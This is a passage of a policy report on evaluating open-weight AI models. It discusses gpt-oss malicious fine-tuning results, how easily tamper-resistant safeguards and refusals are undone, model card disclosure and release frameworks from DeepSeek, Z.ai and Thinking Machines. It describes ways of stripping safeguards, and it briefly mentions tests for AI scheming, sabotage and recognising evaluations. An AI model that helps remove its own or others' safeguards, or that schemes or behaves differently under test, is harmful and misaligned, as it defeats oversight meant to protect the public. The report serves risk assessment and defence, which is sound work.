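They compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 gave a rough idea of absolute danger, and the open-weight models showed what capabilities people could already download. The table gives the biology results and, for some tests, expert baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

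| Biology test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Too close to call |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
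| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web search.

Malicious fine-tuning made little difference to gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance. The altered model's gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge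 to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention by making them against a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

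The study is much more informative than a count of refusals, but it does not measure the worst case. Wallace and colleagues note that someone else might get more out of the model, because the study used small training sets and basic tools and did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. But the study did not maliciously fine-tune the competing open-weight models, and mostly tested them without web search. Those models could therefore be more dangerous than they appeared, which would make the risk added by gpt-oss smaller.

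OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to criticise the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's published account. In that account, METR (2025) considers that OpenAI at least partly dealt with all six of METR's urgent points. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how far either model was from the level that OpenAI considers dangerous.

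### How capable an attacker to assume

The result of any such study depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That upper limit makes sense because an organisation that could build such a model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss, and so adds little to the risk of releasing it.

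It seems right to assume that a skilled person modifies the model, even though OpenAI's biological threshold concerns help for novices. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a novice could not have carried out the training that OpenAI did, and they treat their result as closer to an upper bound on what a novice would gain. But a novice doesn't need to train anything if a skilled person has already done it and posted the result. Hundreds of gpt-oss versions with the refusals removed have appeared since the release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

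METR pointed out a related case that OpenAI's assumptions exclude, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and other people could then misuse its model. To include this case, OpenAI would have had to consider more expensive training, and it might have reached a less reassuring answer.

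Zhang finds that developers often leave such assumptions vague or unstated, and proposes describing every imagined attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would settle the description before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the data. This would stop a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after an unwelcome result. The list of attributes would also make omissions easier to spot. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, are fairly specific about skill and money but do not say how many months their attacker has.

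Even a clear description will go out of date, because a given attacker can make more versions of the model after its release as computing gets cheaper and tools improve. Developers of both hosted and open-weight models can repeat their tests. If the results are worse, the developer of a hosted model can tighten access, but the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and hold back its next model.

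### Whether a safeguard lasts

Developers might avoid some of these difficulties if they could build safeguards that survive tampering. Several research groups have claimed progress, usually by training a model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail or take longer. Researchers test these claims by trying to undo the safeguard and recording how much work it takes.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published by Qi and colleagues in December 2024, re-examined two published defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues summarise its lesson as follows: small changes to an attack's settings can defeat a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard. A defence may therefore pass its designers' test only because they didn't try the settings that would have defeated it.

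Casper and colleagues found the same optimism in later work. Designers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data looks more promising, because the model then has less to reveal. Casper and colleagues report that some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes material from a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests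 as o4-mini, a similarly capable model without that reduction. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

The number of training steps needed to undo a safeguard is a poor measure of its durability. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that lasts ten times longer than its predecessor might therefore add only tens of dollars to an attacker's costs. A more useful measure would be the total cost of restoring the ability the safeguard suppresses, including skilled labour and the search for suitable data. But researchers don't yet know whether finding the data is a serious obstacle.

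*TamperBench* (2026) offers a shared set of tests that could make claims about durability easier to compare. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely failed. It also compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions trained further to follow instructions and behave well. One type withstood tampering better in Llama-3 and the other did in Qwen3, so developers can't safely assume that a result for one family of models will hold for another.

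### When small risks add up

If attackers can eventually undo the safeguards, the developer has to decide whether the model's abilities would be acceptable without them. Developers often do this by estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that posed by existing models and tools. This approach is sound because a model that offers only what people can already find in libraries or widely downloaded models gives attackers little, and withholding it would deprive everyone else of its benefits.

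The answer depends on which alternatives the developer counts. OpenAI's comparison in biology used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public can't get. Wallace and colleagues treat its performance as the upper limit of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If OpenAI's filters and account checks stop most attackers from doing that, the comparison overstates the help they can already get. An open-weight model slightly weaker than o3 could then add considerable risk.

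The result also depends on when the comparison is made. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art only after adding them to the comparison. OpenAI was right to use the latest information, but the case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger partly because two other developers had published their weights first. Özcan and colleagues call the approach a moving target and add that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

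The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that successive releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one seems acceptable. Suppose that a score of 70 on some test marks a serious danger, and that the best open-weight model scores 40. A developer releases a model that scores 43 and truthfully reports that it adds little risk. The next developer releases one that scores 46 and, comparing it with the previous release, reports the same. After ten such releases, anyone can download a model that scores 70, even though each developer truthfully reported only a small increase in risk.

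Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, which in practice means setting a limit that does not change when competitors release new models. Such a limit would have mattered soon after the release of gpt-oss. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag also applied to biology, open-weight models would have reached a similar level by about July 2026.

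A marginal-risk comparison on release day also does not settle how much harm a model could cause later, once people have fine-tuned it further, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. The framework recommends the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models. This is sensible, because developers cannot then point to an existing model as evidence that the release adds little risk. But if the best closed models are dangerous, an open-weight model just below their level may be dangerous too.

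### No method, or no agreement?

Methods for assessing open-weight models exist, but developers and researchers have not agreed on which to use. Casper and colleagues find that tampering evaluations have no established standard procedures, which makes the tests hard to compare or trust. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. For biology and cybersecurity, though, a developer can already test its model with and without safeguards. This need not be expensive, since the Safety Gap Toolkit can remove safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights on a single machine with eight high-end processors. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning takes more money and expertise, but a company that has just trained a frontier model has both.

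Researchers can't reliably convert a test score into a probability of real harm, and they don't know which small set of attacks would represent all the others. They have tested tamper-resistant models mainly against fine-tuning and much less against merging, quantisation and distillation, although each of these can weaken a model's safety. These problems justify caution about calling an open-weight model safe or ranking two developers by results from different tests. A developer can still publish how its own model behaved after tampering, what kind of attacker it assumed and which models it used for comparison.

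## What do developers of open-weight models publish about safety?

Almost every popular open-weight model has a model card, and about three quarters of the cards have a field for safety information. But few developers use evaluations suited to models that anyone can download and alter. Since July 2026, several developers have described more careful procedures for deciding whether to release weights. They have generally been clearer about what they will test than about which results they will publish.

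### RAND's review of 37 model families

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as the different sizes of Llama-3. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published the review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, in May 2026.

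Paskov and colleagues argue that developers mostly rely on evaluation practices designed for closed models, and that these practices miss risks particular to open weights. They propose several "proportional evaluation" approaches instead. Only one of the 37 model families satisfied all of the first four (PE1 to PE4), and most satisfied none of them.

These figures show that almost no developer was already doing everything the researchers consider necessary. They don't show that developers broke a promise, because RAND published its approaches after the developers had released all 37 families, and nobody had agreed to follow them. The count also gives every family equal weight, although a weak model needs less testing than one close to the frontier.

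Weak models still need some testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticises the Chinese developer over the safety testing of its V3.2 model, but accepts that V3.2 probably isn't capable enough to be dangerous. It argues that a developer who skips the tests won't notice when a later model becomes dangerous, and can't recall the weights once they are released. That seems right, and it suggests running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones on any model that comes near a threshold.

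Some developers may also run safety tests they don't publish. In 2025, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for "frontier risks". The article, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'*, adds that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such results. Unpublished tests might make a release safer, but they don't help a hospital or a regulator judge the model it has downloaded.

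### What 500 model cards contain

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of 11 January 2026. They recorded whether each model had a model card, a licence and an acceptable use policy. They also searched the cards for safety-related keywords, grouped according to a list of risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

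| Item | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Keyword on information security | 288 | 57.6% |
| Keyword on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk | 256 | 51.2% |
| Keyword on harmful bias or uniformity | 183 | 36.6% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The keyword rows make safety reporting look better than it is, because a card counts if it contains a single relevant word in any context. Suppose one developer warns that its model "may produce harmful content, including about chemical weapons", while another publishes its model's scores on a chemistry test before and after someone removed its refusals. Both cards would count once in the same row, although only the second contains evidence.

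According to Chae and colleagues, warnings like the first are common. Safety sections often consist of general disclaimers that don't describe how the developer tested the model, what went wrong or which kinds of pressure made the safeguards fail. A reader can't reproduce a disclaimer or use it to judge how the model would respond to, for example, a user who disguises a harmful request as role-play. This explains how three quarters of popular models can have safety fields while most of RAND's 37 families satisfy none of its four approaches.

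The number of keywords depended mostly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, tended to contain few. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability evaluations for Qwen3-Max, although that was a closed model.

Within the sample, downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of keywords, even though more people depend on popular models and might complain about poor documentation. Chae and colleagues conclude that developers' own habits determine what they disclose, and that demand has little influence. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it covers only models that are already popular, and a comparison with obscure models might show that popularity does improve documentation.

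The study has two other weaknesses. Several of the 500 models can belong to one family and share most of their documentation, so the sample contains far fewer than 500 independent decisions about what to disclose. A developer may also publish its best evidence somewhere other than the model's download page. For example, OpenAI described its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss in a separate paper, which a count of words on the download page would mostly or entirely miss. The study is therefore better evidence of what people see when they download a model than of everything the developer has published.

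### Usage policies and licences

An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with a model. Chae and colleagues counted 106 models with such a policy, all of which also had an explicit licence. Another 319 had a licence but no policy. They did not count Alibaba's published usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting all 96 Qwen models as having a policy would raise the total from 106 to 202.

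Leaving them out makes sense if the purpose is to inform users, because someone who downloads a Qwen model may never learn that the policy exists. The policy may also have little legal force. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights and doesn't restrict what they use the model for. If the developer publishes a list of forbidden uses elsewhere, the two documents conflict, and Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail. They add that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to.

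Meta avoids this conflict by building its restrictions into the Llama licence. But a developer still has few ways to find out what people do with copies on their own computers. A usage policy sets limits for honest users and can support a legal claim after someone has caused harm. It is not evidence of what the model can do or how easily someone could misuse it, so a developer that publishes only a policy and a short disclaimer has reported almost nothing about risk.

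### Reporting on training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more promising protections for open-weight models. Casper and colleagues found different developers' results hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering used.

These details matter because, as Casper and colleagues suggest, the success of filtering may depend on how the developer does it. "We removed hazardous content" could describe a thorough filter that took out most of the virology in the training data, or a list of banned words that missed nearly all of it.

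One method of filtering training data that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A developer that has built such a filter already knows roughly what was removed, so it could report the topics, the share of data discarded and an estimate of the errors. It could also list the languages covered, because a filter that works in English may miss the same material in Korean or Arabic.

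Model cards are also vague about how developers used other models in training. Developers often train a new model on text generated by an older one, or use an older model to judge the new one's answers. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. Users then can't tell whether a model's refusals come from its own developer's safety work or were copied, along with any faults, from another company's model.

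### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines has described an assessment that resembles OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. In July 2026, the company published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to explain why it had released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had run its own safety tests, given four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to study how harmful someone could make them.

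The company's own tests had three parts. The first examined what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a wider range of misuse, including tasks in which the model operates other software. For the third, the company wrote harmful prompts and paired them with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and sound. Pairing the prompts is a good idea because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if it were tested only on harmful ones.

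Outside organisations did the remaining work, each covering different subjects. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on how its models should behave, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI, which also developed the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise a test.

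Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledged that showing a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is important but not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use. Comparing test scores alone would miss this kind of risk. A model with no more knowledge of chemistry than its rivals could still be more helpful to an amateur if it can suggest, from a photograph, why an experiment failed.

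For later models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. It might start with monitored access through its own service, or with fine-tuning on its own servers. A model it holds back could become safe enough to release once defenders have had time to prepare. The principle is reasonable but loose, since the company would decide how much evidence is enough, and would do so while its competitors are releasing their own models.

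### Z.ai's staged release and its framework

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened access more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so Z.ai is partly describing its own conduct. The account does not include the partners' findings.

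The value of such a delay depends on what the developer does in the meantime. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The dates alone don't show whether Moonshot used those eleven days to test the model in real use or only to prepare the files.

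Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework in November. It applies to open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the current frontier. The central advice is to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add protection after the release. Developers should weigh four factors:

- where and how people will run the model
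- who might cause harm with it, whether deliberately or by accident
- what the most capable of those people could get it to do
- how well society could withstand the harm

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend an overall judgment and offer no formula. A model that is too dangerous today could therefore be acceptable in two years if hospitals and power companies improve their defences. This is realistic, but it makes the result hard to check. Two honest developers could disagree about how resilient society is, and a developer keen to release its model could choose the more optimistic estimate.

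The advice on testing is more definite. Before training begins, developers should estimate how much more dangerous the planned model would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should simulate tampering, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and closed models. They should repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including changes to the training data, the tools the model can use or how the company releases it. This would catch some of the quiet updates that are left out of reports written only for launches.

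Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after likely modifications | Release the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted version while evaluation continues |
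| Red | The model crosses a limit set for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The green zone requires that risk remain acceptable even for versions of the model with the refusals removed and for versions fine-tuned for harm. A developer can't know this without testing such versions or having good reason to think the model is too weak to pose an unacceptable risk, so it can't rely on the shipped model's refusals. But the table requires only "model documentation" for this zone, which could be much less informative than the tests themselves.

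If a developer discovers after release that an open-weight model is in the red zone, it cannot recall the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* can then recommend only that websites, other companies and defenders try to limit the damage. It also cites Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release remain underdeveloped.

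Z.ai's name on the framework is a good sign, particularly since the company failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment of risk practices in July. But the framework advises developers in general. It doesn't commit Z.ai to placing its next model in a zone or disclosing which zone it chose.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first of its kind written specifically for open weights. DeepSeek still intends to release weights, but it will approve their release separately from access through its website and its API, the connection through which other software uses a hosted model. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek could therefore offer a model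 online without making it downloadable. The company has not yet named any model that it will hold back.

DeepSeek will assess cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assign a tier.

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can release their weights after its standard safety evaluation.
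- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need an analysis against the company's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or exceed the leading closed models. DeepSeek can release their weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

Separate tiers for each area are better than a single ranking. A model that is mediocre at mathematics and essay writing might still be the best available at finding flaws in software, and an average score would hide this.

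The tiers also partly address the problem of small risks adding up. An L1 model can't raise the maximum danger from downloadable models, because a stronger model in that area is already available. Any DeepSeek model that would raise that maximum, even slightly, must go through an analysis against fixed unacceptable outcomes.

But one weakness of the scheme is that a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 would be L2. If a competitor then published the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model would become L1 and no longer need the extra analysis. (In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers.) If the competitor's model was dangerous, DeepSeek could follow its ordinary procedure to release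 one that was nearly as dangerous. DeepSeek's model might also add risk by being cheaper to run or easier to adapt, which Thinking Machines tried to consider with Inkling.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek requires every candidate for open release to be tested without the safeguards it applies on its own servers. This commitment is important but weaker than a tampering evaluation. Switching off the safeguards leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and these can hide its capabilities, as they did with gpt-oss. DeepSeek could therefore keep its commitment and still learn little about what the model would do once someone had trained those refusals away.

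*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes the ethics committee that will decide whether DeepSeek releases a model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, modelling, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. Most of the people making the decision will therefore work for the company that wants to release the model. DeepSeek tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. If an L3 model lacks a sufficient margin of safety, the company may delay it, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

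### Promises to test, withhold and publish

A developer can promise to test a model, to withhold its weights if the results are bad, or to publish what it found. These promises are separate, so a company could test its models thoroughly and stop several dangerous releases without telling the public anything about how it decided.

| Source | Testing | Withholding weights | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
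| Thinking Machines | Treats robust testing as a necessary part of release | Widens access only as far as the evidence supports | Published an account of how it assessed Inkling |
| Z.ai, on GLM-5.3 | Had vetted partners test the model first | Held the weights until evaluations were complete | Described the stages of the release |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework | Recommends tampering tests and full access for auditors | Recommends suspending red-zone releases | Recommends detailed cards, technical reports and evaluation data |
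| DeepSeek | Promises tests without server-side safeguards in four areas | Promises no L3 release without a margin of safety | Promises a statement in each model card |

The first two rows mostly describe past releases, and the third contains advice. Only DeepSeek has rules that show outsiders in some detail what it should do with its next model. A promise about future models is more useful than an account of a past one, because people can compare the company's conduct with it.

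DeepSeek's promise to publish is the weakest part of its policy, because the public would get the least evidence about the models that could do the most harm. Each future model card must state which risks the company evaluated and why it released the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. 刘 says the company will record the margin internally.

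Withholding some of the details is legitimate, because a full account of how close a model comes to helping with a biological weapon, and of which steps it still gets wrong, could help someone trying to build one. That reason doesn't apply to the tier in each area, the names of the models DeepSeek used for comparison, or whether it tested versions with the refusals trained away. A short statement could include all three. It could also just confirm that the company had assessed the four risks and found the release acceptable, which would add little to the disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found.

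Many recent models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning could lead towards harm even when the final answer looks innocent. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, therefore recommends that model and system cards disclose whether a model reasons in this way, whether the developer monitors the full reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. However, the developer can describe only the monitoring on its own service, because whoever runs a downloaded copy decides whether to monitor it.

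## What is reported when a model is fine-tuned or otherwise modified?

Very little is usually reported about modified models. A developer's safety report describes the model that the developer tested, and most people who modify that model publish nothing about how the change affected its safety. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the person doing it has good intentions. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this effect, and public records often don't show which model a modified version came from.

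### Four versions of one model

Suppose a developer launches a large model with a detailed system card, offers it through its own service and publishes the weights. The table shows four kinds of derivative model that could follow.

| Version | Who knows what changed | Who could test it | What they normally publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own smaller or specialised version | The developer | The developer, and anyone else if the weights are public | A short model card, or one shared with the rest of the family |
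| A customer's version, made through the developer's fine-tuning service | The customer and the developer | Both | Nothing |
| A company's product, built on the downloaded weights | The company | The company, and to some extent its customers | Product information, with any safety details often in contracts |
| An individual's public upload | The uploader | Anyone who downloads it | A model card, usually without an account of risks |

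The developer is in the best position to report on smaller versions of its own models, because it can rerun the original tests. It may decide that its report on the largest model covers the rest. This is often reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since the smaller models in a family usually know less. Refusals are harder to predict, as Dombrowski and colleagues' results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 showed.

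A developer's smaller model may also be built from another company's model. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the base models DeepSeek used to make them. Someone who wants the full background of such a model may have to read both developers' documents.

The developer holds the training examples and new weights for each customer's fine-tuned version, so it could test every version automatically. The customer knows what the model is for. Neither has much reason to publish anything. The lack of reporting hardly matters for a tool that ten employees use to sort invoices, but it would matter for an app that thousands of children use.

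The medical software firm in this report's opening example knows which clinical notes it used to train its product. The original developer may not know that the product exists. The hospital can ask the product questions, but it may have no access to the weights or the training data. If the firm started from Llama, it has to meet Meta's requirements on naming, attribution and acceptable use when it distributes the result, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a technical paper that lists the licences of the models used in its experiments. The hospital can learn from those requirements where the model came from, but not whether the product still refuses what Llama refused.

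Individual uploads seldom come with any account of risks. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024, roughly seven in eight of them from single-person accounts. About 16 per cent had a documented evaluation, but only 2.2 per cent had documented risks or limitations. The sample includes original models as well as derivatives and leaves out models that require permission to download, so it is only a rough guide to derivatives. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found safety fields in 75 per cent of popular models in 2026. Part of the difference is probably that well-known companies make many of the popular models, while most of the rest come from individuals.

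### Why the original report does not carry over

A safety test result applies to one set of weights, run with particular instructions and filters. Fine-tuning changes those weights to make the model more likely to give the answers in the new examples. If those examples contain no dangerous requests, the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse such requests, and its refusals can weaken as a side effect.

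In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned the models on popular collections of harmless examples, including Alpaca and Dolly, which teach a model to follow everyday instructions. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

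Qi and colleagues found that after one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of responses with the worst safety score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. All five combinations of model and dataset they tested became less safe. Adjusting the weights in larger steps generally reduced safety more, so a careless customer could end up with a less safe model than these figures suggest. Qi and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might erase some of the models' earlier safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful might conflict with training it to refuse.

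A new use also brings new risks. Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app. They argue that the company should not rely on the model's original safety and should invest as much in safety as the original developer did. That is a lot to ask of a small firm, but only the firm knows that its users are children. An answer about dieting that is acceptable for an adult may harm a twelve-year-old, and the original developer probably never tested for that.

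If the original report includes tests of a version that the developer deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous, those results can still give a rough idea of how dangerous other derivatives could become. They don't show how often a particular school's AI tutor will give a harmful answer.

### Why safety is hard to measure after fine-tuning

More recent evidence is less uniform than the 2023 results. In June 2026, researchers at the National Research Council Canada published *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They fine-tuned four small models on each of five harmless datasets using LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They tried four settings for each combination of model and dataset and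 trained for five passes through the data.

Four of the datasets had checkable answers, such as the solutions to school maths problems, which let the researchers see whether each model had learned its task. Earlier studies often skipped this step, so some of their safety results may come from model versions that nobody would use in practice.

The researchers then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from four existing sources. Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified each response as harmful or not, and a second automatic judge, from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, classified whether the model had complied with the request. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard labeled harmful, for the version of each model that did best at its task.

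| Model | Before fine-tuning | After maths problems | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 27.0 | 8.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 6.8 | 7.0 | 35.8 |

On the maths problems, three models became slightly less safe and one became much safer. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. Qi and colleagues' main results were measured after a single pass, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, though the models and training methods also differed.

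The two large increases in the last column probably overstate how dangerous the models became. The correct answers in the science dataset are single letters, and the Qwen models learned this format so thoroughly that they often replied to the unsafe prompts with a letter too, having lost the ability to answer properly. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a reply of "B" to a request for help with a crime gives no help.

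The choice of prompts could also reverse the result. After training on maths problems, the larger Llama model gave far fewer harmful responses than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more on another set, BeaverTails-Intent. A company could truthfully report that fine-tuning had made this model either safer or less safe.

The two judges also disagreed. As the smallest model was trained on Alpaca, its rate of harmful responses fell while its rate of compliance mostly rose. Both judges could be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the danger. But a reader who saw only one rate would get the wrong impression of the other.

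These problems make it hard to tell whether a remedy works. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which alters the adapter so that it interferes less with the model's safety training. For the larger Llama model on maths problems, the safest SafeLoRA version reduced harmful responses from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 68 to 50 per cent. For the larger Qwen model on one set of science questions, SafeLoRA made safety and accuracy worse. The study covers only small models, English prompts and one method of fine-tuning, so these figures may not apply to larger models, but the problems with judges and prompts are probably more general.

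### What an agreed method for derivatives would need

To find out how fine-tuning changed a model, a company needs to run the original and the modified version on the same prompts, with the same settings and the same judge. It can't learn much by comparing its own score with one in the original developer's report. Earlier work that Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite found that even the amount of randomness in a model's answers can substantially change the result.

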